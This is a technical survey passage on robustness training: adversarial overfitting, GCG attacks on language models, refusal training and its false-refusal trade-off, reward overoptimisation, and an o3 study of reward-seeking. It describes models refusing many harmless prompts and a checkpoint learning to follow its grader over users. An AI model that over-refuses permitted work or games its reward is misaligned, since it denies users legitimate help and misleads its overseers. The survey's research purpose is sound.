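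When the gap between the best and last checkpoints is small, the score depends less on the stopping rule, but the model isn't necessarily more robust. ReBAT's improvement over plain PGD on the smaller network is 3.6 points at the best checkpoint and 8.9 at the last. The extra 5.3 points are useful to someone who can't test checkpoints during training, but someone who can would gain only 3.6.

Even selecting a checkpoint on a validation set can pick the wrong epoch if the attack used is too weak. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) trained a mixture of five classifiers that looked most robust under PGD-20 at epoch 198, near the end of training. Under a stronger attack with 100 steps, robust error was lower at epoch 101 (52.4%) than at epoch 198 (54.7%), so the weaker attack had hidden the overfitting.

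Pang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used fewer attack steps early in training. In one version, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 4.0 points, while robust accuracy fell by 0.9 points under PGD-10 but by 1.9 under AutoAttack.

### What RobustBench requires

A shared benchmark can at least make everyone use the same attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail.

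An eligible classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation while classifying. Classifiers that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the checkpoint, at least privately with the organisers, who rerun the evaluation. The organisers sometimes list an entry without a checkpoint, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it. They also flag entries that use extra training data.

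The rules address the problem that weaker attacks can understate robust error. One classifier had a reported robust error of 47.6%, but AutoAttack raised it to 81.5%, and a more persistent version of one of AutoAttack's four attacks raised it to 92.6%.

The submission instructions from Croce and colleagues require less detail about checkpoints. The record for each entry includes the architecture, ε and whether the entrants used extra data, but has no field for the stopping rule, the validation set or the number of checkpoints tried. The evaluation code is public and runs on the standard test images, so entrants can score every checkpoint before submitting one.

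The validation experiment of Rice and colleagues suggests that this advantage may be only a few tenths of a point, but some entries are that close. On CIFAR-10, the model list in the RobustBench software gives a robust error of 46.6% for the plain PGD classifier of Rice and colleagues and 46.9% for TRADES. The PGD classifier is also twice as wide, so its lead doesn't show that plain PGD is the better training method. (The same list gives the TRADES network a depth of 34 layers, whereas Rice and colleagues describe the architecture they matched as having 28.)

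### Adversarial training of language models

Language models don't always repeat the pattern seen in image classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) converted models from the open Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, then adversarially trained them. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to find tokens that make the classifier mislabel a text when added to the end of it.

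In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to create 200 new altered texts and added these to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some unaltered, and saved a checkpoint. On several tasks, attack success on held-out texts fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on unaltered texts usually held steady or improved. They report no late rise like the one on CIFAR-10.

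This doesn't rule out overfitting in language models, which might appear only in much longer runs. The image classifiers saw every training image up to 200 times. At 1,000 texts per round, a language model would need 4,000 rounds to make 200 passes through the 20,000 texts used for each classification task. Howe and colleagues also tested chat models that write answers, but they did not adversarially train them, so their results can't show whether such models overfit.

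An older experiment did find that extra training reduced robustness. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) fine-tuned a translation model on sentences with altered word endings. One epoch reduced the loss of quality under attack from 56% to 20%, but also lowered quality on unaltered sentences by about 3 points on BLEU, a standard translation score. Three more epochs shrank that drop but left the model less robust to new altered sentences. The experiment used a fixed set of attacks, which may explain why its results differ from those of Howe and colleagues, who kept adding attacks on the latest model.

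Language models can also overfit to a type of attack. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained models only on GCG and tested them on GCG and other attacks. Resistance to GCG improved consistently with the training settings, but the relationship was not significant for some models and unfamiliar attacks. The paper suggests that training on a single attack may be the reason, though attack success against those models was still at most 50%.

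Howe and colleagues found a related limit when they moved the hostile string to other positions in the text. After training on strings at the end, larger models also resisted strings placed 90% of the way through, while some smaller models stopped improving against them. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. A developer who chose the stopping round by testing only strings at the end could therefore keep training a small model long after its resistance to strings placed earlier had levelled off.

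## Refusal training: harmful answers against needless refusals

Judging refusal training takes two error rates. Harmful compliance, H, is the share of harmful prompts, whether or not they are attacks, that get unsafe help. False refusal, F, is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. A language model that refuses every request resists every attack in a test and has a perfect H of 0%, but it also has the worst possible F, 100%. Readers of a paper that reports only H can't tell such a model from a well-trained one.

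### Moving the threshold

A simplified picture shows how training trades one error for the other. Suppose each prompt has a score for how dangerous it looks to the model, and the model refuses when the score is above a threshold t. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and centre on 0 for harmless prompts and on d for harmful ones, then

$$H=\Phi(t-d),\qquad F=\Phi(-t)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With d = 2, a threshold of 2 gives 50% harmful compliance and 2% false refusal. A threshold of 1 gives 16% of each, and a threshold of 0 gives 2% and 50%.

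Trainers can lower the threshold by adding refusal examples, repeating the same examples for more epochs, or setting a stricter target, for instance by labelling borderline prompts as ones to refuse. All of these move the model along the same curve. A better curve requires a larger d, which means the model separates harmful from harmless prompts more clearly. With d = 3, a threshold of 1.5 brings both error rates down to 7%.

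### Varying the safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of safety data in an early controlled experiment. They added between 0 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each mixture. The safety examples paired harmful instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, most of them refusals.

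Without safety data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 hand-checked malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples began to lower harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training data, lowered them substantially. With 2,000 examples, the model responded with needless caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" A rate near 50% on so few prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the experiment shows a large rise but doesn't establish exactly how much safety data is too much.

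The usual utility tests did not detect this problem. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions was 30% without safety data and 33% with 2,000 safety examples, and its reading-comprehension accuracy stayed at 77%. Every version would have passed a utility floor based on these tests. The stopping rule probably did not detect the problem either, because Bianchi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a random sample of the training data, which contained the same refusals.

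*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* varies the kind of data instead. The experimenters sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B for each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in role-play or a hypothetical story. They kept the 2,388 prompts that got harmful answers only some of the time, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. They trained some versions of the model only on these pairs, and others on these pairs alternated with lookalikes, harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks and paired with helpful answers.

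| Training data | Harmful compliance | False refusal, lookalikes | False refusal, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half of the jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half of the jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

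Training only on the hardest jailbreaks cut harmful compliance by more than 9 points, but the model then refused most harmless prompts that resembled a jailbreak. Adding such prompts to the training data raised harmful compliance by 3 points and lowered false refusals on prompts of this kind by 35 points.

The reported checkpoint comes from halfway through the jailbreak prompts, which were sorted from hardest to easiest in two of the versions. The experimenters chose it after seeing how hard the prompts were, which they acknowledge as a weakness. They reasoned that further training would teach the model little, because 76% of the remaining prompts had produced a harmful answer at most three times in 64. This reasoning doesn't depend on test scores, so it left little room to choose a checkpoint for its favorable results. However, they saved a checkpoint every 50 prompts, and testing those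 would have shown whether stopping earlier gave most of the safety improvement with fewer false refusals.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of training length. Bianchi and colleagues trained every model for four epochs, and the Llama-3 experiment used one epoch.

The choice of harmless training examples can also shift the balance between harmful answers and needless refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) builds harmless training data from the cues that set off refusals. When this data resembled the harmful training prompts less closely, refusals rose and attack success fell. In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models trained to answer harmless instructions that they tended to refuse also complied with harmful instructions more often.

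Good results on the skill being taught can hide a rise in false refusals. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests replay, which mixes earlier safety examples into later training. Different versions of replay had similar task scores but could differ in how often the model refused difficult harmless requests. SafeLoRA also reduced a Llama model's compliance with harmful requests but increased its false refusals. The SafeLoRA comparison by Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so it could not have detected such an increase.

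### XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers who measure false refusal need harmless prompts that a model might refuse, because ordinary questions seldom trigger a refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such questions by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word harmlessly, such as "kill" for stopping a Python program. Others ask about crimes in video games, historical atrocities or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person, which help identify models that simply answer everything.

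Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22% when it ran with its original system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 16%.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model with few safety restrictions to write harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrite each as five prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 borderline prompts and about 600 harmful ones. A hard subset contains about 1,000 borderline prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

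XSTest and OR-Bench both leave out much of what people ask. XSTest consists of single English sentences, with no long conversations or documents. The instructions for writing OR-Bench prompts ruled out fictional framing, so the set gives little evidence about novelists' requests or role-play. Neither set covers harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, where the Llama-3 experiment found the most false refusals. Both also over-represent borderline requests, so refusal rates on them don't measure how often an ordinary user is refused.

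Some OR-Bench prompts may be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful (they put the actual share before the vote below 10%). That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the hard subset contains in total. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so selecting prompts by refusals would concentrate the harmful ones in the hard subset, unless later checks removed them. Some apparent false refusals in that subset could therefore be correct.

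The choice of test can have a large effect on a model's score. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of harmless prompts on XSTest and 11.1% on the full OR-Bench set, while Cui and colleagues measured 69.3% on the hard subset. The test can also change how models rank, as Falcon3-7B refused less often than Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench (9.5%) but about twice as often on XSTest (8.9%).

The XSTest refusal rates from Al Hasan and Biswas are probably too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, as if the number of refusals on the 250 safe prompts had been divided by all 450 prompts in the suite. Dividing by 250 instead would make Llama-3-8B's rate 7.6% and leave the ranking unchanged.

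Different definitions of a safe response probably explain part of another disagreement, over whether models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two kinds of refusal across 32 models. In their audit, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals. Cui and colleagues count a harmful prompt as handled safely only if the model refuses it, so a general tendency to refuse raises both their measures. Al Hasan and Biswas also accept an answer that engages with the prompt without causing harm. The studies also used different models and different sets of harmless prompts.

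### Comparing two models

The rates below are from Al Hasan and Biswas, on the full OR-Bench set.

| Model | False refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Qwen-2.5-7B dominates Llama-3-8B because both of its error rates are lower. Its harmful compliance rate is lower by about one answer in 600, and its false refusal rate is lower by more than 10 points on a very large set. Neither Qwen-2.5-7B nor Falcon3-7B dominates the other. Falcon has the lower harmful compliance rate, but again by about one answer, and Qwen has the lower false refusal rate, so nearly anyone would choose Qwen on these figures.

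The choice between Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B depends on the limit set for false refusals. Only DeepSeek meets a 1% limit. If the limit is 15%, both qualify, and Llama is the better choice on harmful compliance, where its rate is much lower.

Another way to compare them is to give both models the same false refusal rate. Any model can become stricter if a program refuses a random share of all requests on its behalf. Raising false refusal from F to F′ in this way lowers harmful compliance to

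$$H'=H\cdot\frac{1-F'}{1-F}$$

If DeepSeek matched Llama's false refusal rate of 11.12% through random refusals, its harmful compliance would still be 26.5%. Sensible safety training would do better, so this figure is a pessimistic estimate of what DeepSeek could achieve at that rate.

Random refusals are also a useful baseline for the Llama-3 experiment. Training on the hardest jailbreaks gave 2.1% harmful compliance and 83.8% false refusal on lookalikes. If the starting model had refused at random often enough to reach the same 83.8%, its harmful compliance would have been 2.4%, so on these two tests the training did little better than random refusal. The trained model did much better on plain harmless prompts, refusing 32% of them, compared with about 80% under random refusal. This suggests that the model had learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak but not whether the request inside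 it was harmful.

The version also trained on lookalikes had clearly learned more than to refuse more often. It had 5.1% harmful compliance at 49.0% false refusal, while adding random refusals to the starting model would have given 7.6% at the same false refusal rate. The benefit of choosing the hardest jailbreaks is less certain. When training included lookalikes, using the hardest half of the jailbreaks gave harmful compliance 2.8 points lower than using a random half. At equal false refusal on lookalikes, the difference shrinks to about 0.7 points, and each version was trained only once.

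### Phrase matching, judge models and people

Error rates also depend on how researchers identify refusals. The quickest method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A judge model, which is a language model that reads and classifies each answer, takes more computing but handles unusual wording better. Röttger and colleagues labelled the XSTest answers by hand, then applied both automatic methods to them, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table counts partial refusals as refusals.

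| Model | Safe prompts refused: people / phrases / judge | Unsafe prompts not refused: people / phrases / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% / 26.8% / 16.0% | 0% / 4.5% / 27.0% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety prompt | 18.8% / 15.2% / 9.6% | 3.5% / 33.0% / 31.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% / 13.2% / 6.4% | 0.5% / 4.0% / 12.0% |

The count of unsafe prompts that Mistral failed to refuse was about nine times as high under phrase matching or the GPT-4 judge as under human labelling. Phrase matching misses refusals in unexpected words. It also mistook some of GPT-4's answers for refusals, such as advice on disposing of a dead hamster that began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". The GPT-4 judge rarely recognised partial refusals.

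The method used to label responses can change whether one model is better than another on both safe and unsafe prompts. According to the human labels, GPT-4 refused fewer safe prompts than Llama 2 but failed to refuse one unsafe prompt, while Llama 2 refused them all, so neither model is better on both. Under either automatic method, GPT-4 is better on both.

Newer judges still disagree, mainly about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models, from the Llama and Qwen families, label all their answers. Across models and benchmarks, the false refusal rates based on the two judges' labels correlated at 0.99, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B on a hate-speech benchmark, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with disclaimers or indirect help.

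One of the researchers then checked 50 disagreements by hand and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and with the Qwen judge in 41. These counts add up to 88, but they should add up to at most 50, because a person can agree with only one of two conflicting labels. The check may have merged refusals and safe answers into one category, in which case some of the 50 weren't disagreements about harm.

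A judge can also label meaningless output from a broken model as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, after which some answered even safety prompts with a single letter. LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, labelled many of these answers unsafe. Phrase matching would also count them as harmful compliance, since a single letter contains no refusal phrase. A checkpoint chosen for its low harmful compliance might therefore have scored better than others only because it still writes in sentences.

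### The rates developers report

Early reports by developers were hard to check. Cui and colleagues note that Meta tested Llama 3 for false refusals with private prompts instead of XSTest, so outsiders could not confirm the exact rates it reported. Their own measurements with public prompts agree with Meta's report that false refusals had fallen. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the rate dropped from 96.0% for Llama-2-70B to 37.7% for Llama-3-70B and to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to a trade-off, since the newer models also answered more harmful prompts.

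Anthropic's system cards, long reports on the tests of each Claude model, cover both kinds of error. The *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives harmless response rates of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Opus 4 on requests that break Anthropic's rules. The published rate for the later Opus 4.5 was 99.78%. Harmful responses therefore fell from 1.24% for Opus 4.1 to 0.22% for Opus 4.5, but false refusals rose from 0.13% to 0.23%, so neither model is better on both measures. The test prompts may have changed between the two models' cards, so the fall in harmful responses is less certain than it looks.

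Rates this close to zero make models hard to compare. A later card from Anthropic adds harder, experimental tests of both harmful and harmless requests.

With the 2026 models, it is harder to tell which version a rate describes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tuned these safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure describes a product in actual use, which few benchmarks do, but it isn't a false refusal rate because it counts sessions rather than requests and includes correct interventions. It is also a reported outcome rather than a target. Anthropic promised to reduce false positives as quickly as possible but didn't say what rate would be low enough.

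In the system card for the same release, Anthropic says the model's rate of false refusals is very low on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Outside testers saw far more refusals on other subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, who reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the test's long computer tasks. The testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

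Both descriptions can be accurate because they cover different requests and the safeguards target particular topics. The score also depends on how testers treat answers from the older model. Vals AI published one set of results that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

For the next release, Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, but the model for general use was Fable 5.1. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a "wider safety margin" against misuse for hacking, and acknowledged that the classifiers that screen requests would still block some harmless uses. If the standard tests ran without those classifiers, the reported false refusal rate understates what Fable 5.1's users encounter, at least on cybersecurity.

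A system prompt can also change the rates without any new training. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat product than without a system prompt, which is how outside developers receive the model. Updates to the chat product's system prompt also largely fixed some weaker responses about suicide and self-harm from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A company that builds its own product on one of these models would need to add similar instructions itself.

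Instructing a model to be both helpful and safe can also make it refuse more harmless prompts, and the size of the effect varies by model. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo this instruction, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rate rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones. Developers therefore can't reliably predict a finished product's refusal rates by testing the model without its instructions.

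### Why products need different operating points

Röttger and colleagues argue that a developer may reasonably accept some false refusals in return for much safer answers to dangerous prompts, because a needless refusal makes a model less helpful but doesn't obviously cause harm. They also note that safety requirements vary by application.

The right balance depends on who uses the product and what could go wrong. If a share h of requests is harmful, and one harmful answer is as bad as w needless refusals, the average cost per request is

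$$C=h\,w\,H+(1-h)\,F$$

If 1% of requests are harmful, the OR-Bench rates above make Llama-3-8B preferable to DeepSeek-R1-7B only when a harmful answer is at least 37 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 10% are harmful, the figure drops to about 3. A public chatbot that attracts people looking for weapons advice could easily meet either condition, while a tool for screened medical researchers might meet neither. These break-even points are probably too high for real products, because few harmless requests are as borderline as those in OR-Bench. If only one in twenty were that borderline, and the models answered all the other harmless requests, the break-even point at 1% harmful requests would be about 2.

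A single required false refusal rate would ignore these differences. It would also mean little without a fixed test, since Llama-3-8B's rate ranges from 4% to 69% depending on the prompts. Developers can still publish the rates of harmful answers and false refusals for each product as users receive it, including its system prompt and classifiers. One pair of rates could not describe both Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has some safeguards lifted.

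## Preference training: how far a model may move from its starting point

Refusal training requires judging how to balance harmful answers against needless refusals, and preference training expresses such judgements as a single score. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, is trained on their choices to give each answer a score, called its reward. The language model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes those with high rewards more likely.

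The reward model only approximates what people want, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. In preference training, the starting model is only an anchor, so a distance of zero from it means that training has changed nothing. This differs from unlearning, where the retain model is the goal and a distance of zero from it means success.

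The best possible solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful prompt 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The trained model then refuses 23% of the time if β is 1, 45% if β is 0.5 and 86% if β is 0.25.

Training approaches these values only if it runs long enough. A short run with a weak penalty can end as far from the starting model as a long run with a strong penalty, so a reader can't tell from β alone how far the model moved.

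### When more reward makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the true reward falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, and then optimised GPT-3 language models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters against the proxies.

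The experiments used two optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning, with the standard algorithm PPO, changes the model's parameters. Best-of-n sampling leaves the parameters unchanged. The model writes n answers, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n.

As optimisation continued, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell, although the proxy reward was still rising. This is reward overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants that depend on the method and the reward model, the true reward followed

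$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The best stopping distance is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, and for reinforcement learning it is a − b log d − b, which gives

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{a/b-1}$$

The true reward at these points is a²/4b for best-of-n and b times the best distance for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance.)

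With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.00, at a distance of 2 (a KL divergence of 4). With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the true reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.48, at a distance of 7.4 (a KL divergence of about 55).

| KL divergence | Answers needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
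|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less at very short distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The best distance depends heavily on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so training could safely go further. In the invented example, lowering b for reinforcement learning from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to about 400. A limit that suits one reward model can therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. The size of the language model mattered much less, as the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

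More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one from a simplified model. The gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This rule closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

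By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of answers, so the figure may not hold for reinforcement learning, which needs far more KL divergence for the same gain.

### A penalty or an early stop

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the run level off closer to the starting model, but the true reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The proxy reward at a given divergence was higher, so the penalty improved the score that trainers normally see without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

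They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. PPO also discourages updates that move the model far from its recent state, which slows its drift from the starting point even without a separate penalty.

Without the penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d grew at a roughly steady rate. If a run reaches a distance of 2 after 100 steps, it should reach the hypothetical optimum of 7.4 after about 370. A step limit can therefore replace a distance limit within one setup, but a different learning rate would change how many steps it takes to reach a given distance.

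### How direct preference optimisation uses its reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. As *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, the best solution of the penalised objective can be rearranged to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. The reward is β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

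$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

NPO, the unlearning method, keeps only the part for the rejected answer.

DPO measures change from a reference model π₀, usually the starting model, but sets no firm limit on that change, because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. The loss is the same whether the preferred answer becomes five times as likely and the rejected one stays the same, or the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. In the second case, some probability has moved to answers that nobody compared. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO and penalised reinforcement learning can produce different models for this kind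 of reason, because the best model under the penalised objective need not minimise the DPO loss.

DPO also has "no natural stopping point" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), because widening the gap between the two answers always lowers the loss. A variant called IPO sets a target gap of 1/(2β) between the answers' log-ratios. With β at 0.1, the target is 5. At that gap, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was in the starting model.

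Overoptimisation affects DPO too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted DPO and similar methods well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these results don't show which formula trainers should use to find the best stopping distance.

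### Equal steps, equal reward or equal distance

The ranking of two preference methods can reverse depending on what a comparison holds constant. In this invented example, method C moves the model away from its starting point twice as fast as method D does.

| Method and steps | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, 100 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| C, 200 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| C, 300 | 36 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
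| D, 100 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D, 200 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| D, 300 | 9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

C scores higher than D at 200 steps (1.1 to 0.9), but D scores higher at 300 steps (1.0 to 0.9). C is ahead by 0.1 when both have a proxy reward of 2.0, and D is ahead by 0.1 when both have a KL divergence of 4.

Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real runs, where best-of-n improved the true reward at much smaller KL divergences than reinforcement learning did. At equal proxy reward the methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning was behind at first and reached a higher peak. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Comparing methods at equal KL divergence only shows which one gains more reward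 for a given departure from the starting model.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, asked that question about safety. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and scored its answers with a reward model trained on preference data. They also estimated the largest gain any method could achieve at each KL divergence by reweighting 10,000 answers per prompt from the starting model. The table gives the highest reward gain at KL divergences up to 9.14. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

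| Method | Settings tried | Gain, best setting | Gain, worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | – | 2.764 | – |
| Best-of-n | – | 2.722 | – |
| GRPO | 13 | 2.117 | 1.886 |
| PPO | 13 | 2.084 | 0.918 |
| DPO | 18 | 1.690 | 0.512 |

Best-of-n nearly reached the limit, but at the largest distances it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is impractical for a product. GRPO's lead over PPO is tiny when both use their best setting, but it would probably be larger with less tuning, because PPO's results varied much more.

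Comparing the area under each method's curve of reward against KL divergence reverses the order of PPO and GRPO, putting PPO ahead. Over five random seeds, PPO's area was between 4.8 and 5.1, and GRPO's was between 3.8 and 4.2. A curve that climbs to a reward of about 2 and gradually flattens would have an area above 9 over the full KL range, so the measured curves probably cover only part of that range. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from its curve extending further, rather than from higher reward at each KL divergence.

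In the DPO results, the gain did not depend on β alone. With β at 0.01 and the same batch size, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the highest gain from 1.690 to 0.516. DPO was also at a disadvantage because PPO and GRPO trained on the reward model that scored the results, and DPO did not. Scoring with that reward model also means the comparison can't detect overoptimisation, because it measures proxy reward, not whether people would find the answers safer.

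A model that refuses too much can still earn a high safety reward. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a learned reward did poorly in safety training, and attributes this to models that exploited the reward model's weaknesses and showed "degenerate refusal behavior". A comparison at matched KL divergence therefore also needs a false refusal rate.

Which training method does better also depends on how people will use the model. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless. They set a target KL divergence of 0.1 for every method and adjusted β during training to keep each run near it. Standard training did better when the model gave one answer, while their method, which encourages varied answers, did better when a program picked the best of four.

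### Early and late checkpoints of o3

Further training can also change why a model behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained general capabilities without safety training, so it is not preference training, but it carries the same risk that a model learns to satisfy whatever scores its answers.

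Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows the grader, the program that scores its answers in training, when the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. The more the copies' coding styles differed in the direction their graders rewarded, the more the checkpoint followed the grader.

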